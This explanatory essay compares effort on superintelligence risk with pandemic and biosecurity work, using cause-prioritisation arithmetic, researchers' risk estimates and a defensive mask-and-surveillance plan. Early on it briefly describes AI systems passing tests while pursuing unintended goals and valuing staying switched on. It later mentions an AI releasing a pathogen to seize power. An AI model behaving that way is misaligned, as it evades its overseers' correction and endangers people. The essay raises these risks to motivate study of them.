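# Does work on superintelligence risk compete with work on pandemics and other catastrophic risks?

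## What is scarce, and what it means for two causes to compete

Superintelligence risk is the chance that AI far more capable than humans causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Catastrophic biological risk is the chance of a pandemic, natural or engineered, far worse than COVID-19. Many more people work on pandemics of all sizes than on keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Some conclude that the next person or dollar should go to AI risk, while others fear that work on AI risk already takes effort from problems like pandemics. Who is right depends partly on what is in short supply.

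A donor can spend each dollar on research into controlling advanced AI or on developing cheaper protective masks, but not on both. A graduate likewise has only one career. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours place loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics nearly level at the top of their list, so the ranking alone will not settle a graduate's choice between them. They also advise taking an excellent opening on a lower-ranked problem over a mediocre one on a top-ranked problem.

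A government funds work on both risks from the same budget that pays for hospitals and schools. In a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh argued that governments underinvest in reducing the risks from both superintelligence and bioterrorism, because the costs fall on present budgets while much of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. He cited a model by the economist Charles Jones in which, under some assumptions, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI makes sense even for people who care nothing about future generations. If Leigh is right, a government may do best to take money for both risks from other parts of its budget.

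### What the two risks cover

80,000 Hours defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans at basically every cognitive task. Systems about as clever as people could also outperform them by thinking much faster and copying themselves. People worry about controlling these systems because developers cannot write a goal into one directly. Developers instead reward behaviour that looks right during training, so a system can pass its tests while pursuing a goal they did not intend, and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal. Superintelligence risk does not include job losses or biased decisions, though people who work on "AI safety" often deal with these too.

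Pandemic preparedness is what a society does in advance to prevent outbreaks or limit their damage, such as watching for new diseases, storing equipment and developing vaccines. Much of this work is dull and easy to put off. The Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025), which discusses work by the economist Alex Tabarrok, uses warehouses of rotting N95 masks to illustrate how unprepared the United States was for COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans.

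Only part of this work aims at catastrophic biological risk. In *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, Zabel (2017) explained that her team at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, focused on events that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. This excluded outbreaks such as Ebola and Zika, which are terrible for the people they strike but have no realistic chance of causing civilisation to collapse. The team tentatively ranked deliberate attacks as the most likely source of such events, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. Zabel noted that most biosecurity specialists worked on much smaller events, partly because funding was hard to get and small outbreaks made their work look relevant.

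Researchers disagree about how far ordinary preparedness also reduces the extreme risk, and the answer changes any comparison of how many people work on each risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), held that the measures that contain limited epidemics would also reduce the danger of a pandemic that ends humanity. Zabel was less sure. She expected the worst pathogens to be engineered, unfamiliar and able to overwhelm hospitals even in rich countries. She thought that persuading governments to take biosecurity seriously might help equally against large and small outbreaks, but that countermeasures designed for the worst cases would more often help only with those. A disease surveillance officer therefore counts as already working on the catastrophic risk on Bostrom's view, but may count for rather little on Zabel's.

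### People, money, budgets, political time and attention

Two causes compete when they draw on the same limited resource and someone could move it from one to the other. Only some kinds of effort meet this condition.

Trained people are the hardest resource to move between the two fields. A virologist and a machine learning researcher could not swap jobs next month. Both fields can use generalists, who can manage a project, start an organisation or write policy, and students who have not yet specialised. 80,000 Hours maintain that biosecurity most needs organisers and engineers, who need not be biologists. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, an essay for people considering such careers, describes a biosecurity field with funding and a clear plan but too few entrepreneurial people to carry out large projects. According to the essay, AI work lacks people skilled in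 machine learning, communications and diplomacy. If so, the two fields compete strongly for a fairly small group of people and very little for anyone else.

Whether two causes compete for a donor's money depends on what else that donor would fund. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that fear of future superintelligence was drawing concern away from harms that AI was already doing. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that money for superintelligence risk would not move to those present harms. Much of it came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, whose purpose was to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's whole future. If the fund gave up on AI, Alexander expected it to turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and he saw no reason for it to pay for work on unemployment. He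 was guessing at donors' second choices without data, but if he was right, money that donors concerned with existential risk give to AI work might otherwise have gone to pandemics.

Public budgets are larger and more strictly divided. Health departments usually pay for vaccines and disease surveillance, while science or technology departments pay for research on AI, and an official in one cannot spend the other's money. The trade-off arises when a finance minister divides the total between departments, and even then the government can increase the total through taxes or borrowing.

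Political time cannot grow in that way. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many dangers at once. A bill on AI and a bill on laboratory safety may compete for time in the legislature even if they need different experts.

Public attention is the hardest to assess. Richards and colleagues treat it as finite too, and add that people take cues from one another about what to notice, so public debate tends to concentrate on a few subjects. Alexander doubted that concern works like a fixed stock. If it did, people would regularly argue that the world should worry less about nuclear war and more about the civil war in Ethiopia, and almost nobody does. He thought that concern about one subject can raise, lower or have no effect on concern about another, and that it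 is hard to tell which is happening. The rarity of such arguments is weak evidence against a fixed stock, since, as Alexander himself notes, campaigners may simply think it rude to attack each other's causes.

A cause can attract plenty of attention and still have few people working on it. Bostrom said in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview, that the control of advanced AI had come to need very able researchers more than attention.

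### Opportunity cost, margins and displacement

Suppose a food bank has 20 volunteers packing parcels and two delivering them by van. The packers fill 400 parcels an hour, an average of 20 each, but the drivers can deliver only 100. A new volunteer arrives who can do either job.

Her opportunity cost is the good she gives up by not taking the best alternative. If she packs, that is the deliveries she could have made. Her marginal impact is the difference she makes to the result as one more person. A twenty-first packer would feed nobody, because 300 parcels an hour already pile up by the door, while a third driver might get 50 more to people's homes. We can't work this out from the packers' average of 20 parcels, or from the fact that there are only two drivers. If the food bank has no third van, another driver would add nothing either.

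Packing and driving are complements, because each makes the other more valuable. Displacement, by contrast, occurs when effort on one task reduces the effort that would otherwise have gone to another. A volunteer who leaves the packing table to drive a van displaces an hour of packing for every hour she drives, while a driver who would otherwise have spent the morning in bed displaces none.

The same reasoning can be written down for the two risks. Let *a* be the good that one more person does on superintelligence risk and *b* the good that one more person does on pandemics. Let *d* be the number of people whom pandemic work loses for each person whom AI work gains. Then the net good of adding a person to AI is

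*a* − *d* × *b*

When *d* is 1, every recruit to AI comes out of pandemic work, and the move helps only if *a* exceeds *b*. When *d* is 0, the whole of *a* is a gain, even if the same person would have done more good in pandemic work. If interest in AI brings new people into biosecurity, *d* is negative and both fields grow. Work in one field can also make work in the other more valuable, which raises *a* or *b* rather than changing *d*.

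A graduate with an offer from each field faces the first case. If she would otherwise have gone into banking, her decision to work on AI takes nobody from pandemics, although she still passes up the good she could have done on pandemics. The effect of her choice also depends on where her employer's second choice for the job goes instead. The notes to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), discuss this as replaceability, the idea that one person's choice of work sets off a chain of changes in where others work.

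### Where the argument from small numbers came from

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. The comparison later circulated with dung beetles instead. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* checked that version and found more papers on dung beetles, after excluding irrelevant papers on extinction. However, a count of papers is a poor measure of total effort because it leaves out everyone who works outside the scientific community.

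The figure for AI was starker. In an undated interview about *Superintelligence* on the Oxford Martin School website, Bostrom guessed that "about six people" in the world were working on the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system to human purposes. He drew the practical conclusion in The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015), saying that world peace would help too, but that three more people or another million dollars would hardly change how peaceful the world is, while the same sum looked well spent on the control problem.

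That argument is about margins, so it requires both a low headcount and work where a small addition makes a noticeable difference. Bostrom included the second condition in his book, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 29*, which says projects should be "elastic" to effort, yielding a lot for each unit put in. But his comparison was with world peace, so it left open whether three more people would achieve more on AI than on pandemics.

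Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has put millions into research on controlling AI, gave a different reason in the Oxford Martin School article. He said that getting AI right would help with the other existential risks, but that solving those would not help with AI.

The charge of distraction is about as old. *Atlantic interview with Nick Bostrom*, a 2012 post, reproduces a question about why resources should not go to humanity's existing problems first. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, answered the same objection with "we should do both", which it called the easy answer and perhaps the correct one. It also argued that, on widely accepted moral assumptions, reducing existential risk is the dominant priority, which suggests that the two would not get equal weight.

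In August 2015 the dispute reached effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), the Vox columnist Dylan Matthews complained that the movement's many tech workers were turning it from global poverty towards an AI apocalypse. *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015), by Hutchinson and a co-author, answered that those who focused on AI were a minority, and that some members thought the right number of people on the problem was "quite a bit above zero". One reader commented that many people who would not give their own next donation to an AI charity would still give something to AI safety if they were dividing up all the funding in the world. A person can therefore favour more work on AI overall and still give their next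 donation to work on pandemics.

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or thought they distracted from the technology's nearer-term benefits and moral problems.

By 2023 much of that profession had changed its position. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the danger of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 names. The statement did not rank AI against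 pandemics or propose how to divide money between them. Richards and colleagues objected to the phrase "global priority", which in their view necessarily implies taking attention and resources from something else.

### Four views

One view is that the next person or dollar should go to superintelligence risk, because the danger is greatest there and so few people work on it. In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that AI is the larger danger but that a number of generalists should now move to biosecurity, which she thinks is more neglected and has more straightforward tasks. Critics such as Richards and colleagues argue that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention and resources from pandemics and other pressing problems. Others hold that the two kinds of work help each other, since better masks and earlier detection would protect people from a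 pathogen whether it came from nature or from "people, AIs, or some combination", in the words of the biosecurity worker jefftk (*Personal Effort to Reduce Biorisk*, 2026).

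## The view that superintelligence risk should come first because so few work on it

The fullest recent statement of this view comes from Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote its 2026 guide to choosing a problem. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* describes how he reached it. He began with global health because the United States alone spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, while all countries together give under $200 billion in aid to people who are far poorer. He then looked for even larger problems with even fewer people working on them, which led him to factory farming, then to threats to humanity's whole future, and finally to AI.

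In the guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Alignment means building AI that acts as its makers intend, and control means safeguards that prevent disaster if alignment fails. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful, and millions of people work on climate change or global health. Todd writes that someone who switched to this work now could be among the first 10,000 people on the problem.

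The argument also depends on the size of the danger, since a problem can be neglected without being important. Todd cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. Todd thinks 5 per cent is too low.

### The three factors

Todd combines the two halves in a formula. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute made it quantitative in late 2014.

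What a graduate wants to know is how much good one more person would do on a problem. This is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into parts. Start with the quantity wanted:

good done ÷ extra person

Now multiply and divide it by the share of the problem solved, and do the same with the percentage increase in effort. Neither step changes its value, and the result can be regrouped:

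good per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) and the third is neglectedness. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt admitted that splitting the expression this way is mathematically trivial and seems only to complicate matters, but he defended it because the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

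Neglectedness is the easiest to measure. In a field of *N* people, one more person increases the effort by 1/*N*, so a newcomer adds 10 per cent to a field of ten and 0.1 per cent to a field of 1,000. Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness", because people often call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more effort, which is what the formula should help to decide.

The equation is true by definition because its terms cancel. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that it holds no matter how results depend on effort, so it can't by itself show how promising future work is. To conclude that the next person will achieve a lot because few people work on a problem, we also need to know how tractability changes as a field grows.

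### Why the next person achieves less in a larger field

People tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt's example is that the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st will. He also proposed a specific rate at which returns decline, which he called the law of logarithmic returns, though he meant "law" only as a good first approximation.

His theoretical case assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulty varies enormously, and that the harder ones are not generally more valuable. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. The first batch would take 10 person-years, the next 100 and the last 1,000. Solving each batch would do about the same amount of good, so a person-year spent on the last batch would achieve about a hundredth as much as one spent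 on the first.

In symbols, if the share of the problem solved grows as *k* ln *N*, where *k* is a constant that measures tractability, the next person solves a further share of about *k*/*N*. Multiply by the scale *B*, and the good done by the next person is

*B* × *k* ÷ *N*

Doubling the size of the field halves what the next person achieves.

Cotton-Barratt's original 2014 derivation reached the same form. He was estimating the value of an extra dollar of research on a problem of unknown difficulty, not trying to reproduce Karnofsky's three factors. In that model *k* equals *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the total spent so far and *p* is the chance of success by the time the total reaches *y*. Because of the logarithm, even large errors about difficulty change *k* fairly little. If a problem has an even chance of being solved by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level,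 *k* is about 0.11. If spending would have to reach 10,000 times its current level for the same chance, *k* is about 0.05, so a hundredfold change in estimated difficulty only halves *k*. *k* can be far smaller for a problem that may be impossible, because then *p* itself is tiny.

Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially, as the law of logarithmic returns predicts. He expects the law to fail at the very start and end of a field. One study he cites found that in young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If progress follows that pattern, making a field 100 times larger lowers the next person's impact by a factor of ten, rather than 100 as under the law. Research on controlling superintelligence may well be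 young enough for this to matter. There are also broader objections to relying on a field's size at all.

### A hundredfold difference

Suppose two problems are equally tractable and each will kill 100 million people if nobody solves it, but 1,000 people work on one and 100,000 on the other.

| | Field of 1,000 people | Field of 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved for each 1% of the problem solved | 1 million | 1 million |
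| Share solved for each 1% increase in effort | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Increase in effort from one more person | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Lives saved by one more person | 1,000 | 10 |

The next person saves 100 times as many lives in the smaller field only because fewer people already work there. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, two points represent a factor of ten, so the smaller field leads by four points. 80,000 Hours treats a lead of three points or fewer as a close call, so four points is just enough for them to be reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice.

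The argument emphasizes field size partly because field sizes differ so much. The scoring tables allow neglectedness to vary by a factor of a million and tractability by a factor of 10,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts the real spread of tractability at only a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even so, if the larger field in the example were 100 times as tractable, the two would tie.

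How closely the example resembles AI and pandemics depends on who counts as working on each. An older 80,000 Hours article, *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact*, puts spending on AI alignment at about a hundredth of spending on pandemic prevention. In the 2026 guide, Todd uses rough upper estimates of $1 billion a year for alignment and control and $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics, only a tenfold gap. He also considers pandemics unusually solvable. If pandemic work is ten times as tractable, that cancels AI's advantage from being more neglected, which may help explain why he ranks the two risks nearly equal.

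80,000 Hours also warns against measuring scale for one problem and neglectedness for another. Someone who counts every disease surveillance officer as working on pandemics must also count the harm from every outbreak. To compare AI with catastrophic biological risk alone, they should count only the work relevant to that biological risk.

### Ten thousand people and 80 million lives

The formula gives ratios between problems, but in a note to the guide Todd also tries to estimate directly what one person's work on AI risk is worth. He finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risk by 1 per cent. One per cent of the world's population of about 8 billion is 80 million, so each of the 10,000 would save 8,000 lives on average.

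The 80 million lives saved are an expected value. Most likely the work would make no difference, because the catastrophe would have happened anyway or would never have happened. But there is a small chance that the work saves everyone.

The calculation works only if "1 per cent" means one percentage point. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent saves 80 million lives in expectation. If the risk fell by 1 per cent of its current level, from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, that would save 8 million lives in expectation, or 800 for each person.

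The world's population is the only number in the estimate that comes from measurement. Todd guesses that 10,000 people could achieve a full percentage point, and he offers no calculation to support this. He concedes that progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise than progress on global health or pandemics, and that people in the field disagree radically about what needs doing. The estimate also assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Superintelligence risk includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the number of deaths in those outcomes could be much smaller.

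Todd thinks 8,000 lives is probably too low, and it is already about 20 times what he thinks a person could save by taking a well-paid job and giving to global health charities throughout their career. That implies the donor would save about 400 lives by giving $1.2 million, at the guide's price of $3,000 a life. Todd's guess would have to be 20 times too high for the donor to save as many lives, which would mean 10,000 people lowered the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point.

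The 8,000 is an average, but a graduate choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more person. Suppose the whole percentage point came from the field growing from 1,000 people to 10,000, with logarithmic returns. The first newcomer would save about 35,000 lives in expectation and the last about 3,500. If Todd's guess is right, people who join early save far more lives than the average suggests, and this advantage shrinks as others join.

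### Why Todd discounts the largest ratios

If one problem is 100 times larger than another and 100 times more neglected, multiplying the two factors implies that it is 10,000 times better to work on. 80,000 Hours gets ratios like this from its scores but does not believe them.

One reason is regression to the mean. Every estimate contains some error, and the top item on a long list has probably been overestimated. Todd started from a ranking of health treatments by how much illness they prevented per dollar, in which the best did about 15,000 times as well as the worst. Later checks found mistakes that had exaggerated the top result. After correction, the best treatments stayed at the top, but with a smaller lead. Estimates of AI risk rest on much weaker data than trials of medicines provide, so their errors could be larger.

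A small field is also some evidence of low tractability, because people tend to leave intractable problems alone. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet few research institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Anyone who multiplies the factors as if neglectedness and tractability were independent will therefore overrate small fields.

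Todd adds that experts who disagree may know something he does not, that resources spent on one issue spill over to others, and that the future is so unpredictable that work on an apparently minor problem may turn out to be useful. These points affect his main claim, that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as work on the best global health programmes. AI risk receives under 1 per cent as much investment as global health, so the formula gives a factor of about 100 if scale and tractability are equal. He thinks AI risk is larger in scale but less tractable, and keeps the figure of 100 to try to balance these considerations.

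### Future generations and people alive now

80,000 Hours accept that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. They propose that threats to humanity's survival are neglected for a bad reason, which is that the main beneficiaries of work on them have not been born. Future people cannot vote or buy anything, so governments and markets have little reason to serve them. Someone who cares about future people a hundred times as much as society does should expect to find opportunities that are, judged by their own values, about a hundred times as good as usual.

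The argument draws on longtermism, the view that protecting the interests of future generations is among the most important moral tasks today. Todd asks readers to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest. A child's cut from that glass would matter just as much in 100 years as tomorrow. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and even 100 million years would allow a million generations, at one per century. A catastrophe that prevented all of them would be vastly worse than one that killed everybody alive but somehow did not affect future generations.

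The case for working on AI risk does not depend on giving weight to future generations. Todd's estimate of 80 million lives counts only people alive today, which is why he calls it an underestimate. Neel Nanda, who worked full time on AI safety, argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022) that introductions to effective altruism should say less about the philosophy of future generations, which he called an unnecessary distraction. He did not really consider himself a longtermist and gave people alive today significant priority over those in the distant future. He thought it enough to believe that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent.

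Anyone who argues only from the lives of people alive today needs a different explanation for the neglect, since governments already spend heavily to keep their citizens safe. Nanda's explanation was that the claims about superintelligence risk sound weird and most smart people do not believe them. Whether those people are wrong to stay away depends on whether the claims are true, and the small number of people in the field does not help settle that.

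Longtermism matters more when the alternative to work on AI is work on pandemics. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is only about 1 per cent worse for people alive now, but it is incomparably worse for a longtermist because it also ends humanity's future.

The same reasoning applies to an engineered pandemic that kills 90 per cent of people. Lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 72 million lives in expectation, compared with 80 million for the same reduction in the chance of extinction by AI. The two are almost equal if only people alive today are counted, but for a longtermist who expects the pandemic's survivors to rebuild, the reduction in AI risk is worth far more.

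Nanda found it easier to see how AI could kill everyone than how a pathogen could, since a pathogen would have to reach people in submarines, bunkers and remote Australian farms. He put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent for AI and at least 0.1 per cent for biology, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The biology figure is a lower bound, and he said he had thought much less about that subject. It also excludes pandemics that would kill billions but not everyone, which matter almost as much as extinction to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

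## The view that the next person should now go to pandemics

Like Todd, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI is the greater danger. In October 2025 she put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. She still thought that a number of effective altruists working as generalists on AI safety and policy should probably switch to biosecurity.

She argued that biosecurity is much more neglected than AI and has plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the problem. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. The switch would suit engineers and physicists, people who doubted that their AI work was doing any good, and people who enjoy technical problems but would not make good machine learning researchers. She limited the advice to "the current margin", so it could be right for the next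 hundred people but not the next thousand.

Cotra said that biology was not her field and that she had largely taken the risk figure from a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He gave the same 1 to 3 per cent in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, and also used the interview to recruit staff. Her figure therefore does not independently confirm his, though his may well be right. Julian Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, agreed with her advice to generalists but said that he had not thought about it a great deal either.

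Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether the figure for biology included pandemics that AI helps to cause. Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to make worse weapons, but not an AI releasing a pathogen to seize power. Pandemic defences would help in that case too, so she thought her comparison somewhat favoured AI.

Lifland also objected that comparing chances of catastrophe leaves out much of what is at stake with AI, such as how good the future will be if humanity survives. He suggested working on whatever will shape the future most, especially if it may arrive soon. Cotra agreed that people who shared these concerns and were suited to working on them had a much stronger reason than most to choose AI. But she said the vast majority of generalists in AI were working on takeover and ordinary misuse, which she thought could fairly be compared with pandemics.

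### The break-even point

Under logarithmic returns, the good done by the next person is scale times tractability (*k*), divided by the size of the field (*N*). If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the chance of each (*R*) can stand in for its scale, and the next person does equal good in either field when

*N*(AI) ÷ *N*(bio) = [*R*(AI) ÷ *R*(bio)] × [*k*(AI) ÷ *k*(bio)]

The midpoints of Cotra's ranges are 25 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for pandemics. If the two problems are equally tractable, the next person does more good in biosecurity when AI gets more than 12.5 times as much effort, and more good in AI when it gets less. Across her ranges, this break-even ratio runs from 6.7 (20 per cent against 3) to 30 (30 per cent against 1).

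The ratio is lower if biosecurity is more tractable. 80,000 Hours estimates that 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and the last column uses that figure to show how many people would work in biosecurity at break-even.

| Tractability of biosecurity compared with AI | Break-even ratio of effort | People in biosecurity at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12.5 | 80 |
| Twice as high | 6.25 | 160 |
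| Five times as high | 2.5 | 400 |
| 12.5 times as high | 1 | 1,000 |

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie said that fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies that would cover the worst biological scenarios. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a later recruitment appeal, puts the number at about 160. The ratio is 10 with 100 people in biosecurity and 6.25 with 160. Both are below 12.5, so on these numbers neglectedness alone does not support Cotra's advice. With 160 people, biosecurity would also have to be more than twice as tractable as AI work to support it. The requirement would be lower if the AI total included everyone in AI policy, some of whom Cotra was addressing.

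She thinks biosecurity is more tractable, though she gives no figure. Snyder-Beattie's team believes its plan could at least halve the biological risk. Halving a 2 per cent risk would remove one percentage point, and Todd guesses that 10,000 people could reduce the risk from AI by the same amount. If 1,000 people could carry out the biosecurity plan, each would reduce risk ten times as much on average as one of Todd's 10,000. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, and both estimates of risk reduction come from people who recommend the work.

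If biosecurity is five times as tractable as AI risk, the 1,160 people in the two fields should be split 2.5 to 1, with about 830 on AI and 330 on biosecurity. About 170 people should therefore move from AI to biosecurity, after which the advice to go into pandemic work no longer holds.

Cotra's point about an AI that uses a pathogen to seize power also changes the calculation. If a tenth of the AI risk came through biological weapons, biodefence would apply to 4.5 percentage points of risk instead of 2. The break-even ratio at equal tractability would fall from 12.5 to about 5.6.

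### An earlier version from 2021

Simon Grimm, who worked in biosecurity, made a similar argument in November 2021 in the online discussion *What high-level change would you make to EA strategy?* (Young 2021). Grimm noted that 18 per cent of engaged effective altruists worked on AI and 4 per cent on biosecurity. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. AI had 4.5 times as many people but only about three times the risk, so Grimm concluded with moderate confidence that more people should move to biosecurity.

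The two percentages also appear in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which took them from a 2019 survey of the movement's most engaged members. That article also estimated annual funding, at $40 million for AI and $41 million for biosecurity. Valuing a year of someone's work at $100,000 brought the totals to $83 million for AI and $51 million for biosecurity. By that measure, AI had only 1.6 times the resources for three times the risk, which reverses Grimm's conclusion.

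80,000 Hours warned that the $100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten. At $1 million a year, the ratio rises to 3.4, a little above the break-even ratio of 3. Biosecurity then keeps a slight advantage, much smaller than the one Grimm found by counting people alone. People at a 2020 meeting of effective altruism's leaders wanted 28 per cent of resources to go to AI and 9 per cent to biosecurity, a ratio close to that of Ord's risk estimates. All these figures describe the movement around 2019, so no one can use them to decide where to work now.

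### The work said to be waiting

Snyder-Beattie set out his team's plan in *The Four Pillars* (2025). He argued that nobody can list every possible pathogen in advance, but that every pathogen must enter a body to harm it. The lungs are the hardest route to block, so the plan begins with masks.

It favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable, tight-fitting masks with replaceable filters. A typical one keeps out 99 per cent of particles, works for six months on one set of filters and lasts more than ten years in storage. If two people both wear masks that also filter exhaled air, the number of particles passing between them falls by a factor of 10,000.

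Snyder-Beattie wants 30 million of these masks ready by the end of 2027 for Americans who keep power, water and hospitals running, at a total cost of less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, while *The Four Pillars* lists current prices of $20 to $80. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. Someone has to find out whether those masks are good enough, buy them, store them and plan how to deliver them within 24 hours, and little of that work requires a biologist. Snyder-Beattie was looking for someone to lead a non-profit that would handle manufacturing and distribution.

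People also need somewhere safe to take the masks off. The plan proposes cleaning indoor air with filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours that appear safe to breathe. Researchers still need to test how well some of these work. The aim is a guide that would let ordinary people protect a building within two weeks. Developing it might cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

The third task is to notice a new disease early, even one that causes no symptoms at first. Laboratories can do this by reading all the genetic material in samples, such as wastewater, instead of testing for known diseases. The aim is to identify a new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, that means finding it when about 0.1 per cent of people have had it, because ten doublings over the next month would take it to almost everyone.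 Snyder-Beattie expected a first system to cost under $100 million a year.

He thought all three might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Vaccines and drugs, the fourth pillar, would follow once scientists had identified the pathogen. The plan assumes that people will wear masks properly if infection means certain death, so masks may help less in a milder pandemic.

Scharfman and Strahle wrote in *Biosecurity Strategy* (October 2026) that suitable measures existed but there were no teams to prioritise and deploy them. They too were recruiting, since their publisher, BlueDot Impact, trains and funds people to enter the field. Their account supports Cotra's claim that biosecurity has work for capable generalists. It also suggests that the work is harder to start than "straightforward" implies, since the plan still lacked people to carry it out a year after it appeared.

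### Why people may still avoid the field

Biosecurity specialists keep some of their reasons secret because publishing them could help an attacker. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* warns newcomers about such information hazards. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part I*, Snyder-Beattie mentions many examples that he will not describe publicly. One reader of *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* complained that newcomers struggle to learn what specialists think because much of the field's knowledge is in private documents and chats. Students therefore have to take part of the case for biological risk on trust, whereas they can read most of the case for AI risk.

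Getting a job in biosecurity can also be difficult. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says the field tends to suit people who are mid-career or later, though it also lists new fellowships and grants for people changing careers. *Is biosecurity oversaturated?* reports a rumour that each technical job gets 50 or more qualified applicants. If that is true, one more applicant with laboratory skills adds very little, even if few people work in the field. The field could still be short of founders, because a field with few organisations has few jobs to offer.

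Others doubt that a pandemic could end humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Cotra that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, and that when people did tell him their fears, he did not find them plausible. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, had already criticised Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, pointing out that civilisation survived plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in whole regions. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but an expert he quotes judged that they never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

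A commenter on Thorstad's essay objected that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that no evidence from today could show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. That is a fair answer to the charge that evidence is missing, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 1 in 30.

Snyder-Beattie answered Thorstad with the example of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards them, warned against making them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie said the scientists' change of mind had cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria from 1 or 2 per cent to perhaps 0.25 per cent.

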